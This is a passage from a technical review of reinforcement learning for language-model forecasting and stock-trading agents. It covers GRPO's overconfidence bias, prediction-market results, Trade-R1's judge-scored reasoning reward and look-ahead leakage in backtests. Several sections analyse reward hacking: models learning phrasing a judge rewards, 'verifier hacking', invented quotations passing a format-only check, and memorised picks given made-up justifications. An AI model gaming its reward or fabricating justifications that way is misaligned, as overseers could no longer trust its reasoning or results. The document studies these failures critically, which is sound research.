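| Brier score of the 65% forecast | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2125 |
| Brier score of the 75% forecast | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.2125 |
| Advantage of 75%, without division | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0 |
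| Advantage of 75%, with division | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The higher forecast gains 0.06 when the event happens and loses 0.14 when it doesn't, which cancel on average (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14). In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes. The higher forecast then gains 70% of the time and loses the same amount 30% of the time, so training makes it more likely.

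The same happens with 75% and 85%, although 75% is now the better forecast. Whatever the two forecasts are, the higher one wins whenever the event happens, so training keeps pushing the model towards 100%.

Larger groups keep more information about the size of each error but have a similar bias. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that with the division, the expected advantage of a forecast is approximately

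p × (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀.

Here r₁ is the forecast's reward if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if the event doesn't happen. Without σ₁ and σ₀, the formula gives the true advantage. But once most forecasts are above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the larger σ₀ shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

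*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extends this analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. It shows that in large groups, training pushes the model towards a distorted target. The target is each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, with the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a true probability of 70% and all the forecasts are close to 70%. The rewards then vary 7/3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, and the target is 84%. When the forecasts reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, then 97%. If the true probability is 50%, the target equals whatever the model currently forecasts, so a model that gives a coin toss a 90% chance of heads would get no correction on average.

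Ye and colleagues find that when a question has three or more possible answers, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on artificial data with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories and gave each category a random true probability. A very simple model learned to choose one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category, with the log score as its reward.

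With the division, the model learned to answer 99% whenever the true probability was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the most extreme answers allowed would give an error of about 0.24, so the model was about as overconfident as it could be.

The second experiment used results from a CRISPR screen, a laboratory experiment that reduces the activity of one gene at a time. A language model with 4 billion parameters predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. On genes held out of training, its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which also don't use the division, had errors of about 0.04.

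The share of correct yes-or-no answers was almost the same with the division (67%) as without it (68%). A designer who checked only this figure would have missed the problem, because forecasts of 70% and 99% both count as "yes".

The CRISPR comparison exaggerates how badly GRPO would do if used carefully. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models near the end of training, when the other three had their best validation rewards. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so a designer who monitored it would have stopped training sooner.

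Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model and 1,028 Polymarket events, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in another. In both pairs, the division made the Brier and log scores progressively worse during training, while accuracy stayed about the same. The forecasts became too extreme, as in the earlier experiments.

Their log reward also had a small flaw, because it was not strictly proper for very unlikely outcomes. To avoid infinite penalties, which the Brier score cannot produce, they treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. If an outcome has a true chance of 0.05%, a forecast of zero then gets the same penalty as a forecast of 0.05% when the outcome occurs, and scores slightly better when it doesn't.

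### One pass through the questions

Turtel and colleagues compared standard GRPO with a version that leaves out the division and with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one answer, the model wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

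These percentages don't by themselves show which model was better calibrated. Some Polymarket questions are nearly settled before they close, and a good forecaster should give them extreme probabilities. The controlled experiments by Bereket and Leskovec and by Ye and colleagues are stronger evidence that the division causes overconfidence.

After the researchers removed the division, some of the modified model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish. They added guard-rails that reduced the reward for gibberish, irrelevant text in other languages and forecasts without an explanation. They then trained on a larger set that included 100,000 computer-generated questions. With these changes, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, and gibberish was less common but still occurred.

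The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, which kept it from learning the luck in particular outcomes as if it were a pattern. Turtel and his colleagues report that repeated passes over the questions led to severe overfitting, because the model memorised what had happened instead of learning how to forecast.

Repetition isn't always this harmful. Bereket and Leskovec made up to 16 passes through their CRISPR data, and the three methods without the division remained well calibrated on new genes. But when new questions are plentiful, training on each question only once is a simple safeguard, especially for news events, whose outcomes a language model can easily memorise.

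### Accuracy compared with the market

The test set contained 1,265 later questions. Turtel and his colleagues compared their models with Polymarket's prices and with o1, a much larger model from OpenAI. A model that gave no usable forecast for a question scored 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
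| o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the original model. The ReMax result was also significantly better than o1's, but it combined seven forecasts for each question, which reduces random error. The modified GRPO model's advantage over o1 was not statistically significant. Both trained models were much less accurate than the market price, which they were not given.

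The differences in calibration between the trained models and the market are harder to interpret. With 1,265 questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a measured error of about 0.03, because the number of events in each bin varies by chance.

### How a less accurate forecaster can make money

Turtel and his colleagues then simulated a bet on every test question. If the model's forecast was above the market price, the bet was one contract that paid $1 if the event happened. Otherwise, the bet was one contract that paid $1 if it didn't. Each contract cost one cent more than the last quoted price, to allow for fees and other trading costs. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts made $52 on purchases of $433, compared with $39 for o1.

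The researchers do not give a margin of error for the total profit, but it can be estimated from the market's Brier score. Before costs, the profit or loss on each bet is the difference between the outcome and the price. The average square of that difference is the market's Brier score, 0.151, so each bet has a standard deviation of about $0.39. For 1,265 independent bets, the standard error of the total is about $14 (0.39 × √1,265), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $25 to $79.

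The bets were probably not independent, because prediction markets often list several questions about the same event. If the bets came in groups of four that won or lost together, the standard error would double and the interval would just include zero.

The $13 difference between the two models is weaker evidence. When both models bet on the same side, they make the same profit, so the difference comes only from questions on which they disagreed. If they disagreed on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of the difference would also be about $14. The difference would be statistically significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about 70 questions.

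A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still make money, because its choice of bet depends only on whether its forecast is above or below the price. The Brier score also depends on how far the forecast is from the truth. Suppose the market price is $0.50, the true probability is 60% and the model forecasts 90%. The market's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the model's is 0.33, which is worse. But the model buys a contract for $0.51 that is worth $0.60 on average, for an average profit of nine cents.

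Nearly all the profit came from questions with a market price between 40 and 60 cents. On these, the ReMax model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price was close to 0 or 100 cents, betting against the market did no better than chance.

This pattern may show real skill on uncertain questions, but it could also come from stale prices. The price of a new contract may be near 50 cents because hardly anyone has traded it, and a buyer may not be able to get the last quoted price. The simulated profit averaged only about four cents a contract, and almost all of that profit would have disappeared if trading had cost five cents a contract instead of one. All four models in the simulation, including the untrained one, made money, which is another reason to suspect that some of the prices were easy to beat.

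A trial with real money would help settle this. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that a later forecaster trained on questions generated from news articles also lacks such a trial.

The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. Three of the five authors worked for Lightning Rod Labs, which promotes its own forecasting models and describes training on real-world outcomes as its "core proprietary methodology". The company's software generated the 100,000 extra training questions. This makes independent replication more important, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

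### Filling in the reward a day later

Turtel and his colleagues trained on questions whose answers were already known, so they had to keep later information out of the headlines. Questions about the real future avoid this problem, but the reward is not available when the model answers. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training system that waits for it:

1. At 20:00 each day, the system selects 500 questions that should have answers by the next day.
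2. The model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. The system stores the searches, reasoning and forecasts.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and calculates each forecast's negative Brier score.
4. GRPO updates the model using the stored forecasts and their new rewards.

The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved each model after every day of training and later tested all the versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell.

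The system did not block prediction markets or betting odds from the models' searches, so the models may have improved partly by learning to look up the crowd's opinion. Han and colleagues leave the effect of this information to future work.

Delay also affects which questions are scored. Over five days, 35.65% of the questions were discarded because the system could not find their answers on schedule. This can bias the reward if some outcomes take longer to appear than others. Suppose half of all events happen, and the system finds 80% of the "yes" answers on time but only 50% of the "no" answers. It would discard 35% of the questions, and 62% of the rest would have the answer "yes". Training with a proper scoring rule would then lead the model to forecast 62% instead of 50%.

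Longer delays would also make the stored forecasts out of date. On FutureWorld's schedule, the model produces each new batch of forecasts half an hour before it learns from the previous one, so every reward applies to forecasts from a version of the model that is one update old. With daily updates and questions that take three months to resolve, that version would be about 90 updates old.

### Forecasters that choose their own evidence

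To get more training from scarce outcomes, Ye and colleagues had their model make forecasts on several dates before each event. For each forecast, the model searched a news archive, using only articles available by that date. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events, with each event's single outcome providing the reward for all its forecasts.

On 230 later events, the model trained on several dates per event had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for the model trained on one date per event and 0.731 for the original model. These scores add up the errors for every possible answer, so they are not comparable with Turtel's. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. The crowd was still more accurate than the best trained model. On geometric average, it gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability.

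Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let a model search for evidence during training. They used GRPO with a Brier reward and made a single pass through 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 on 265 test questions, and it became less likely to finish without giving a forecast. (With so few questions, even perfect calibration would give a measured error of about 0.07.)

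Afifi and his colleagues at the company Future Principle emphasise that their model did better than four commercial ones, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.256 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. The questions were difficult because the researchers had left out any with a market price below 10 cents or above 90 cents, but the market scored 0.189.

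When the models could see the market price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. Seeing the price improved the trained model's score by about 0.04, several times the largest improvement measured from training.

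## A language model trained to pick stocks

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick stocks and rewarded it with the excess return on its picks over the next ten trading days, whereas Turtel and colleagues rewarded theirs for accurate probabilities. Because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, *Trade-R1* could also use a second model to score that reasoning and reduce the reward when a gain followed a poor argument. If the scoring works, it gives information about skill that a single return can't.

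### Rewarding the right rating

An earlier model with a similar name, from a different group, had a coarser reward. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write reports on twelve large US companies and two index funds. Each report ends with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. To determine the correct rating, they smoothed the price, calculated returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, divided each return by its recent volatility and took a weighted average. The highest 15% of these averages count as strong buy, the next 32% as buy, then 38% as hold, 12% as sell and 3% as strong sell.

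These labels avoid some problems of a raw return. Dividing by volatility removes the extra credit for a share that always moves a lot, and a 40% jump gets no more credit than any other strong buy.

The reward is 1 for the right rating, 0.75 for the right direction at the wrong strength, and between −0.75 and −2.25 for other mistakes. Only 15% of the labels are sell or strong sell, so a model that ignored its input would do best by always answering "buy". It would average about −0.06 under the reward table as printed, compared with −0.33 for "hold" and −0.92 for "sell". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of large companies in a rising market biases the model towards buying. The largest penalty in their table is for answering "strong sell" when the right rating is "strong buy", although they say false optimism should be penalised most.

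Their labelling algorithm has a more serious inconsistency. The text describes returns after the report's date, but the printed algorithm compares the current price with the prices 3, 7 and 15 days earlier. If the researchers trained the model that way, it could infer most ratings from the recent prices in its prompt, and the reward would train it to describe a trend instead of predicting one.

Two further rewards depend on the text of the report. One favours five to seven sections with headings and bullet points. The other favours points that include a quotation and a source, but its formula checks only for the formatting that marks them, so an invented quotation scores as high as a real one.

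In a test on market data from June to August 2024, the trained model gained an average of 5.0% on five shares and an index fund. A version trained only to imitate example reports gained 1.8%, and one trained only by reinforcement learning gained 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues left these three months out of the training data, which otherwise continue until May 2025, so the model had learned from nine months of data that a trader in the summer of 2024 could not have seen.

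### How Trade-R1 scores an argument

Sun and colleagues regard Trading-R1 as still driven mainly by outcomes. Their own work starts from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each day the model receives about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of news, prices and commentary, and an instruction to follow one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. It recommends up to five trades, and the researchers weight the chosen shares by company size. The return, r, is the portfolio's gain over ten trading days, minus the gain of the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies and minus 0.3% for trading costs.

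Training used Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025. About 240 trading days and 15 styles give 3,600 prompts, but the year has only about 24 non-overlapping ten-day windows. Picks of different shares add some independent information, but much less than 3,600 independent prompts would.

The check on the reasoning, which the researchers call triangular verification, has four steps:

1. A program finds every passage in the input that mentions a recommended share.
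2. A second program keeps the passages closest in meaning to the model's answer. These are the evidence.
3. A larger language model, the judge, scores three pairs: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence.
4. The average of the three scores is the reasoning score, s, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Selecting evidence first cuts the judge's input from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000, and it also improved returns. In the Chinese test, the model trained with the four-step check gained 37.8%, compared with 26.5% for a model trained with a judge given the whole input. The untrained model gained 32.6%, so training with a weak judge may be worse than no training.

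### Combining the score with the return

Sun and colleagues tested two rewards. The additive reward is r + 2s. The gated reward multiplies the return by a factor that depends on the reasoning:

- r × (0.5 + s) if the picks beat the index
- r × (2 − s) if they don't

A good argument therefore increases the reward for a gain and reduces the penalty for a loss. The table compares both rewards with the product r × s and gives returns in percentage points.

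| Return | Reasoning score | Additive | Gated | Simple product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| +3 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| −3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| −3 | 0.3 | −2.4 | −5.1 | −0.9 |

The simple product is flawed because a worse argument reduces the penalty for a loss. In an experiment, the model trained on this product had an average reasoning score of 0.711 when its picks made money and 0.578 when they lost money. The gated model's scores were 0.975 and 0.966.

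Sun and colleagues conclude that the first model learned to argue badly to soften its losses. But the model doesn't know the outcome when it writes, so it would have to predict which picks will lose. The gap could also mean that its better arguments accompanied better picks.

### Results in China and the US

The test ran from July to October 2025 in both markets, though none of the models had trained on US data. The ± figures are standard deviations. Sun and colleagues trained each model five times, but the standard deviations for the reasoning scores are so large that they probably reflect variation between individual answers rather than between training runs.

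| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 0.897 ± 0.166 | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 0.774 ± 0.284 |
| Return only | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 0.437 ± 0.354 | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 0.659 ± 0.353 |
| Additive reward | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 0.956 ± 0.098 | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 0.758 ± 0.312 |
| Gated reward | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 0.974 ± 0.060 | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 0.777 ± 0.308 |
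| Market index | 17.91% | – | 10.43% | – |

In China, training on returns alone raised the return by five percentage points and halved the reasoning score. The gated model earned almost exactly as much as the return-only model and scored much higher on reasoning.

In the US, all three kinds of training lowered the average return. Sun and colleagues' claim that the gated model generalises better across markets holds only in comparison with the other trained models. Even its lead of 2.7 points over the return-only model is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.0 points across training runs. Gated training had no measurable benefit over no training on US shares, as the untrained model earned 1.6 points more, a difference well within the spread of both, and their reasoning scores were practically equal.

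All the models earned more than the index, but they took more risk. The CSI 300 had a Sharpe ratio of 3.31 over these months, higher than any model in the Chinese test. The S&P 500 had a ratio of 2.42, while the four Qwen models in the US test had ratios between 1.47 and 2.18.

Sun and colleagues also tested three larger models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, without further training. These models earned between 18.4% and 21.3% in the US, more than any of the Qwen models. In China they earned between 22.9% and 26.8%, less than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. That model's lead is hard to attribute to better analysis. It may have tended to pick the kinds of shares that happened to do well that summer.

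### Eight windows and one judge

Four months contain about eight separate ten-day windows. Because all five runs traded in the same months, the standard deviations don't reflect the uncertainty from having so few windows. They measure only the randomness of training and of the model's answers.

Suppose the difference in return between two of these portfolios has a yearly volatility of 10%. Over four months, its standard deviation is 10% × √(1/3), or about 5.8%. Chance could then easily account for the five points that return-only training added in China. Portfolios with many shares in common would differ less, but the published results don't include how much these portfolios overlap.

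The reasoning scores have a different weakness, which is that Sun and colleagues report as a result the same score s that they used as a reward. They name only one judge, a model called Doubao-seed-1.8, and describe no human check of its scores. The rise from 0.897 to 0.974 therefore shows that the gated model got better at earning high scores from this judge, which is what it was trained to do. It might have become a better analyst, or it might have learned phrasing that the judge scores highly. Its US score barely differs from the untrained model's, which gives little support to the idea that it learned to reason more carefully in general.

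The fall from 0.897 to 0.437 is stronger evidence, and the return-only model's reasoning probably did get worse. That model was never trained against the judge, so its training didn't reward it for raising or lowering the judge's scores.

### Did the model memorise past winners?

Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to a model rewarded only for returns becoming a "momentum machine". It memorises the shares that did well during training, recommends them again regardless of the news, and generates a made-up justification. This is plausible, since the training year gives the model many chances to learn that a particular company's shares went up.

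The paper gives only three indirect signs of this: lower reasoning scores, more invented facts and weaker results in the US. A direct test could count how many of the model's picks in the test period were among the best performers of the training year, and compare this with the untrained model's picks. Another could replace the news about a company with bad news and check whether the model still recommends the stock.

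Each of these results has another possible explanation. Return-only training doesn't reward clear arguments, so the text could get worse even if the model still chose shares by reading the news. The US result doesn't test memory of Chinese shares, because the model had to choose from different companies. The model might have learned to prefer certain industries or larger risks, which raised returns in one market but not the other. In China, where memorised names would matter most, the return-only model did well on new data. Memorisation would explain this only if the previous year's winners kept rising.

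### Extra reward for volatile shares

The gated reward has a side effect that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. Its two formulas are equivalent to a single one:

gated reward = 1.25 × r + (s − 0.75) × |r|

Here |r| is the absolute value of the return. The terms add up to (0.5 + s) × r for a gain and (2 − s) × r for a loss.

The judge has no access to later prices, so an answer gets the same s whether its picks go on to rise or fall. Averaged over possible returns, the first term of the reward is 1.25 times the expected excess return. The second term is proportional to the average size of the return, which is larger for volatile shares. It is a bonus when s is above 0.75, zero at 0.75 and a penalty below that. If s is 1 and the returns are symmetric around zero, the first term is zero and the average reward is a quarter of the mean absolute return. The model is then rewarded for picks with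 no expected profit, and the reward is larger if the picks are more volatile.

The next table gives the average reward for two shares with no expected excess return, assuming normally distributed returns.

| Standard deviation over ten days | Average size of return | Reward if s = 1 | Reward if s = 0.75 | Reward if s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 3.2% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 12% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

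If the argument is perfect, the quieter share needs an expected excess return of about 1.2% every ten days to earn the same reward as the volatile one. The volatile share could lose 1.9% on average and still break even. This is the opposite of asymmetric dampening, the market-making reward that penalises volatile positions by shrinking gains but not losses. The untrained model already scored 0.897 in the Chinese test, so the bonus probably favoured volatile picks from early in training.

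The same formula casts doubt on the theoretical argument for the gate. Sun and colleagues argue that the gate improves the signal-to-noise ratio because a lucky gain with s = 0 counts only half, which cuts the variance by 75%. But they analyse only gains. An unlucky loss with the same score counts double, and across gains and losses the expected return has a weight of 1.25 whatever the score. If returns are symmetric around zero, the rest of the reward is uncorrelated with the return, so the noise also grows by a factor of at least 1.25. The gate can teach a model to argue better, but for a given score it can't make a return more informative about skill.

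The size of the volatility bonus's effect on Trade-R1 is unclear. Training used GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of eight answers. This cancels most of the bonus if the volatile picks in a group rise and fall together, but leaves most of it if they move independently. In the Chinese test, the deepest fall from a peak was 12.0% for the gated model and 10.9% for the return-only model, but it was also 12.0% for the additive model, whose reward has no volatility bonus. The gated and return-only portfolios had nearly the same return and Sharpe ratio, so their overall volatility must have been similar. Each test portfolio combined the picks of all 15 styles, which would hide much of the volatility of individual shares.

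A designer could remove the bonus for volatility by multiplying gains by 0.25 + s and losses by 2.25 − s. Both factors equal 1.25 at s = 1, so volatility would add nothing to the reward for a perfect argument and would reduce the reward for a weaker one. Nobody appears to have tried this in training, and the penalty might lead the model to pick only shares with low volatility.

### A second proxy

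Checking the reasoning can still help, despite the flaw in this formula. Market returns are slow and noisy, while a judge can detect an invented earnings figure immediately and in every answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of language models' shortcuts on science questions, conjectures that shortcuts are a rational response to rewards for the final answer alone. Guessing an answer and then checking it always does better than giving up, and a guess earns the same reward as a derivation. If that is right, training should penalise a bad process as well as a bad outcome, though the study did not test this with a training experiment. The argument is stronger for shares than for science questions, because about half of random picks beat a typical share.

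The objection is that s is itself a proxy. It measures whether an argument looks consistent with the evidence, whereas the designers want arguments that predict returns. An argument can be accurate and consistent yet fail to predict returns, for example if the market price already reflects the news. After training, the gated model scored 0.975 on gains and 0.966 on losses, so the score barely distinguished good picks from bad ones.

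The check also can't show that the argument caused the decision. Suppose a model remembers that a share beat the index by 20% after a certain date in the training data. Recommending it with no sensible argument earns a gated reward of 10, while adding a convincing argument from that day's news raises the reward to 30. Both rewards are positive, so the gate doesn't stop the model from learning to pick shares from remembered returns. It also rewards the model for adding a convincing argument to a remembered pick, and on most days the news about a large company contains something favourable.

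Sun and colleagues print an example answer that shows how loose the connection can be. The prompt gave the model US news from August 2025 and instructed it to find distressed companies with new management. The news mentioned no new management at any company the model considered, and the model wrote this repeatedly. It then wrote that strong earnings might be a sign of new management, and recommended five stocks anyway.

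*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates the general problem in an exercise with known answers. A language model has to replace six digits according to a rule and write out the resulting 12-digit string of 1s and 2s. The automatic check covers only the last two digits, so training rewards a wrong answer with the right ending as much as a correct one. A random string passes one time in four but is correct only one time in 4,096. The experimenters can compare the reward with true correctness. A designer of trading models has no known answers to compare against, and would have to wait years for returns to show whether better-scored arguments lead to better picks.

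Sun and colleagues raise the same worry. They stopped training at a preset step to save computing costs, before the model had fully converged. They say longer training might lead it to find subtle ways around the check, which they call "verifier hacking", and leave this as an open question. Scoring the saved versions of the model with a judge from another developer would be a simple first test. If the training judge's scores kept rising while the second judge's fell, the model would be exploiting the training judge.

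### Other ways to use a language model

Two later projects avoid scoring a trader's arguments, though neither repeats the Trade-R1 experiment. In *GIFT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to design the reward and a small PPO agent to trade. The language model writes extra inputs for the agent and adds terms to its reward, such as penalties for drawdown (a fall from an earlier peak) and frequent trading. The researchers train an agent with each design on past data, report the results to the language model and ask for improvements. They select the best design and freeze it before the test period begins.

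On US technology and healthcare shares, agents with these designs had higher Sharpe ratios than ordinary PPO agents in all six test periods between 2020 and 2023, though some differences were tiny, such as 4.23 compared with 4.22. The agent can't deceive a judge because it writes no arguments, but each added term is another proxy. Choosing the best of many designs on past data also brings back the selection problem of backtesting.

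*Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, a 2026 ICML paper, moves further from realised returns. Its training data are multiple-choice questions drawn from classic textbooks and historical markets, each with worked reasoning. A committee of AI models verifies the questions, and the researchers add variations to make shortcuts harder to learn. This replaces market noise with the committee's judgement of the right answer, so training would include any error the committee makes consistently.

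## Trading models tested on remembered and live markets

A language model can pick past winners without skill if its training text describes what happened next. Sun and colleagues tested Trade-R1 on months after its training data. Many other researchers have tested trading models on years covered by the models' training text, and the published profits have often shrunk in tests on newer data or a wider choice of stocks.

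### How recall earns a reward

Look-ahead leakage occurs when an agent's decision uses information that nobody had at the time. This information can come from faulty backtest data that includes the next day's price, or from a language model's memory of its training text. Suppose a researcher shows a model only news from before 3 January 2023 and asks whether to buy Nvidia shares. If the model's training text included articles about Nvidia's huge rise that year, it may answer "buy" for that reason. The backtest would then show a large profit, and checking the input data would not reveal the leak.

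In reinforcement learning, the same answer gets a high advantage, so training strengthens whatever produced it, whether recall or analysis. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each Polymarket question only once to prevent memorisation, but this doesn't help if the outcome is older than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, because the model has already learned the answer before the first pass.

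Leakage can affect even an agent that reads no text. Darmanin and Vella (2025), in *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, had GPT-4o mini write a monthly strategy for each of six large US companies. They combined each strategy's direction and confidence into one number and added it to the state of a Q-learning trader. They report that this guidance improved returns and risk. But all their data came from 2012 to 2020, before the language model existed.

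Suppose the monthly signal is right 80% of the time on old data because of recall, but only half the time on new data. The trader learns to follow a signal that will be worthless in future, and testing on old data can't reveal this.

### Five agents before and after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both (13.8% and 13.4%), but all five agents had lower total returns (by 50–72%) and lower Sharpe ratios (by 51–62%) in the later period.

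Using the same index and periods with similar market returns helps isolate the effect of memory, but one period on each side of the cutoff provides little evidence. An annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents' results are not independent because they traded in the same two periods.

The researchers call the later returns "a statistical zero", which is too strong. In their own test from July 2024 to June 2025, one of the five agents, TradingAgents, earned more than buying and holding on all six assets the researchers chose. On Nvidia, it gained 59%, compared with 28% for holding the shares. A one-year test on six well-known assets can't establish skill, but the profits had not disappeared.

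Three further experiments tested for memory more directly. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 answered 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on share prices to 93% on reactions to events. Price answers had to be within 1% of the true value for full marks, so guessing can't explain these results.

In the second, Li, Zeng and colleagues changed or removed news in the agents' inputs, replaced prices with averages or random walks, and altered financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to memory. However, an agent that always predicts a rise would keep 100% of its predictions without remembering anything. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would show how many predictions stay the same when the model cannot rely on memory.

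In the third experiment, the researchers controlled what the models had read by fine-tuning two small models on data from 2020 to 2022 about 30 large US companies. On the first half of 2022, which the training data covered, the models' accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and from 55% to 77%. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by about a fifth of its original level in both models. A developer who saw only the first result would have concluded that training had worked.

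The researchers' own safeguard, FactFin, has the language model write a trading program instead of making each decision itself. A search then favours programs whose decisions change when the inputs change. FactFin out-earned nine alternatives on all six assets, and only 24–34% of its decisions stayed the same after the inputs were altered. That low percentage is weak evidence of less recall, because the search optimised the same measure and a program that reacted to every meaningless price movement would also score well.

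### More stocks and longer periods

A backtest can also make an agent look better than it is because its designers chose favourable stocks or dates. FinMem, another of the five agents, was originally tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a system for testing whether such results last.

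They first repeated FinMem's test on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023. The table shows total returns.

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem, as published | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% |

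Every rerun was less profitable than the corresponding published result, even though GPT-4o's training text covers this period. Training on text about the outcomes was evidently not enough to make the model trade well.

The researchers then extended the test to as many as 20 years, from 2004 to 2024. FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, clearly had the highest yearly returns only on Tesla. On the other three stocks, buying and holding or another conventional strategy did as well or better.

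These four companies are still famous because they succeeded, so choosing them for a test relies on hindsight. To avoid this, Li, Kim and colleagues used fixed rules to choose stocks from the S&P 500's membership at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the stock exchange. With five randomly chosen stocks at a time, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buying and holding, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem.

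When the rule selected recent winners, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. After subtracting the return explained by market exposure, the researchers estimated that FinAgent earned an extra 6.6%, but with a p-value of 0.35, this estimate is too uncertain to show skill or rule it out.

FINSABER did not remove the language models' memories. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this makes their negative result stronger, because any leakage should have helped the agents. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show how much of the remaining profit came from recall.

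The two studies tested different explanations. *Profit Mirage* compared dates before and after the cutoff, while FINSABER widened the choice of stocks and years without controlling for memory. Applying FINSABER's selection rules on both sides of a cutoff would test both explanations together. The agents' poor results also suggest that recall is uneven. A model may remember how Tesla's stock reacted to a famous event but remember little about an obscure company on an ordinary day in 2006.

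### Six models with real money

In a live trial, models cannot recall the outcome because nobody has written about it yet. In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models made decisions every two or three minutes. They received prices and other numerical data but no news, and Nof1 instructed them to maximise profit.

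The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder published:

| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

(Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, slightly more than the 59% in the table.)

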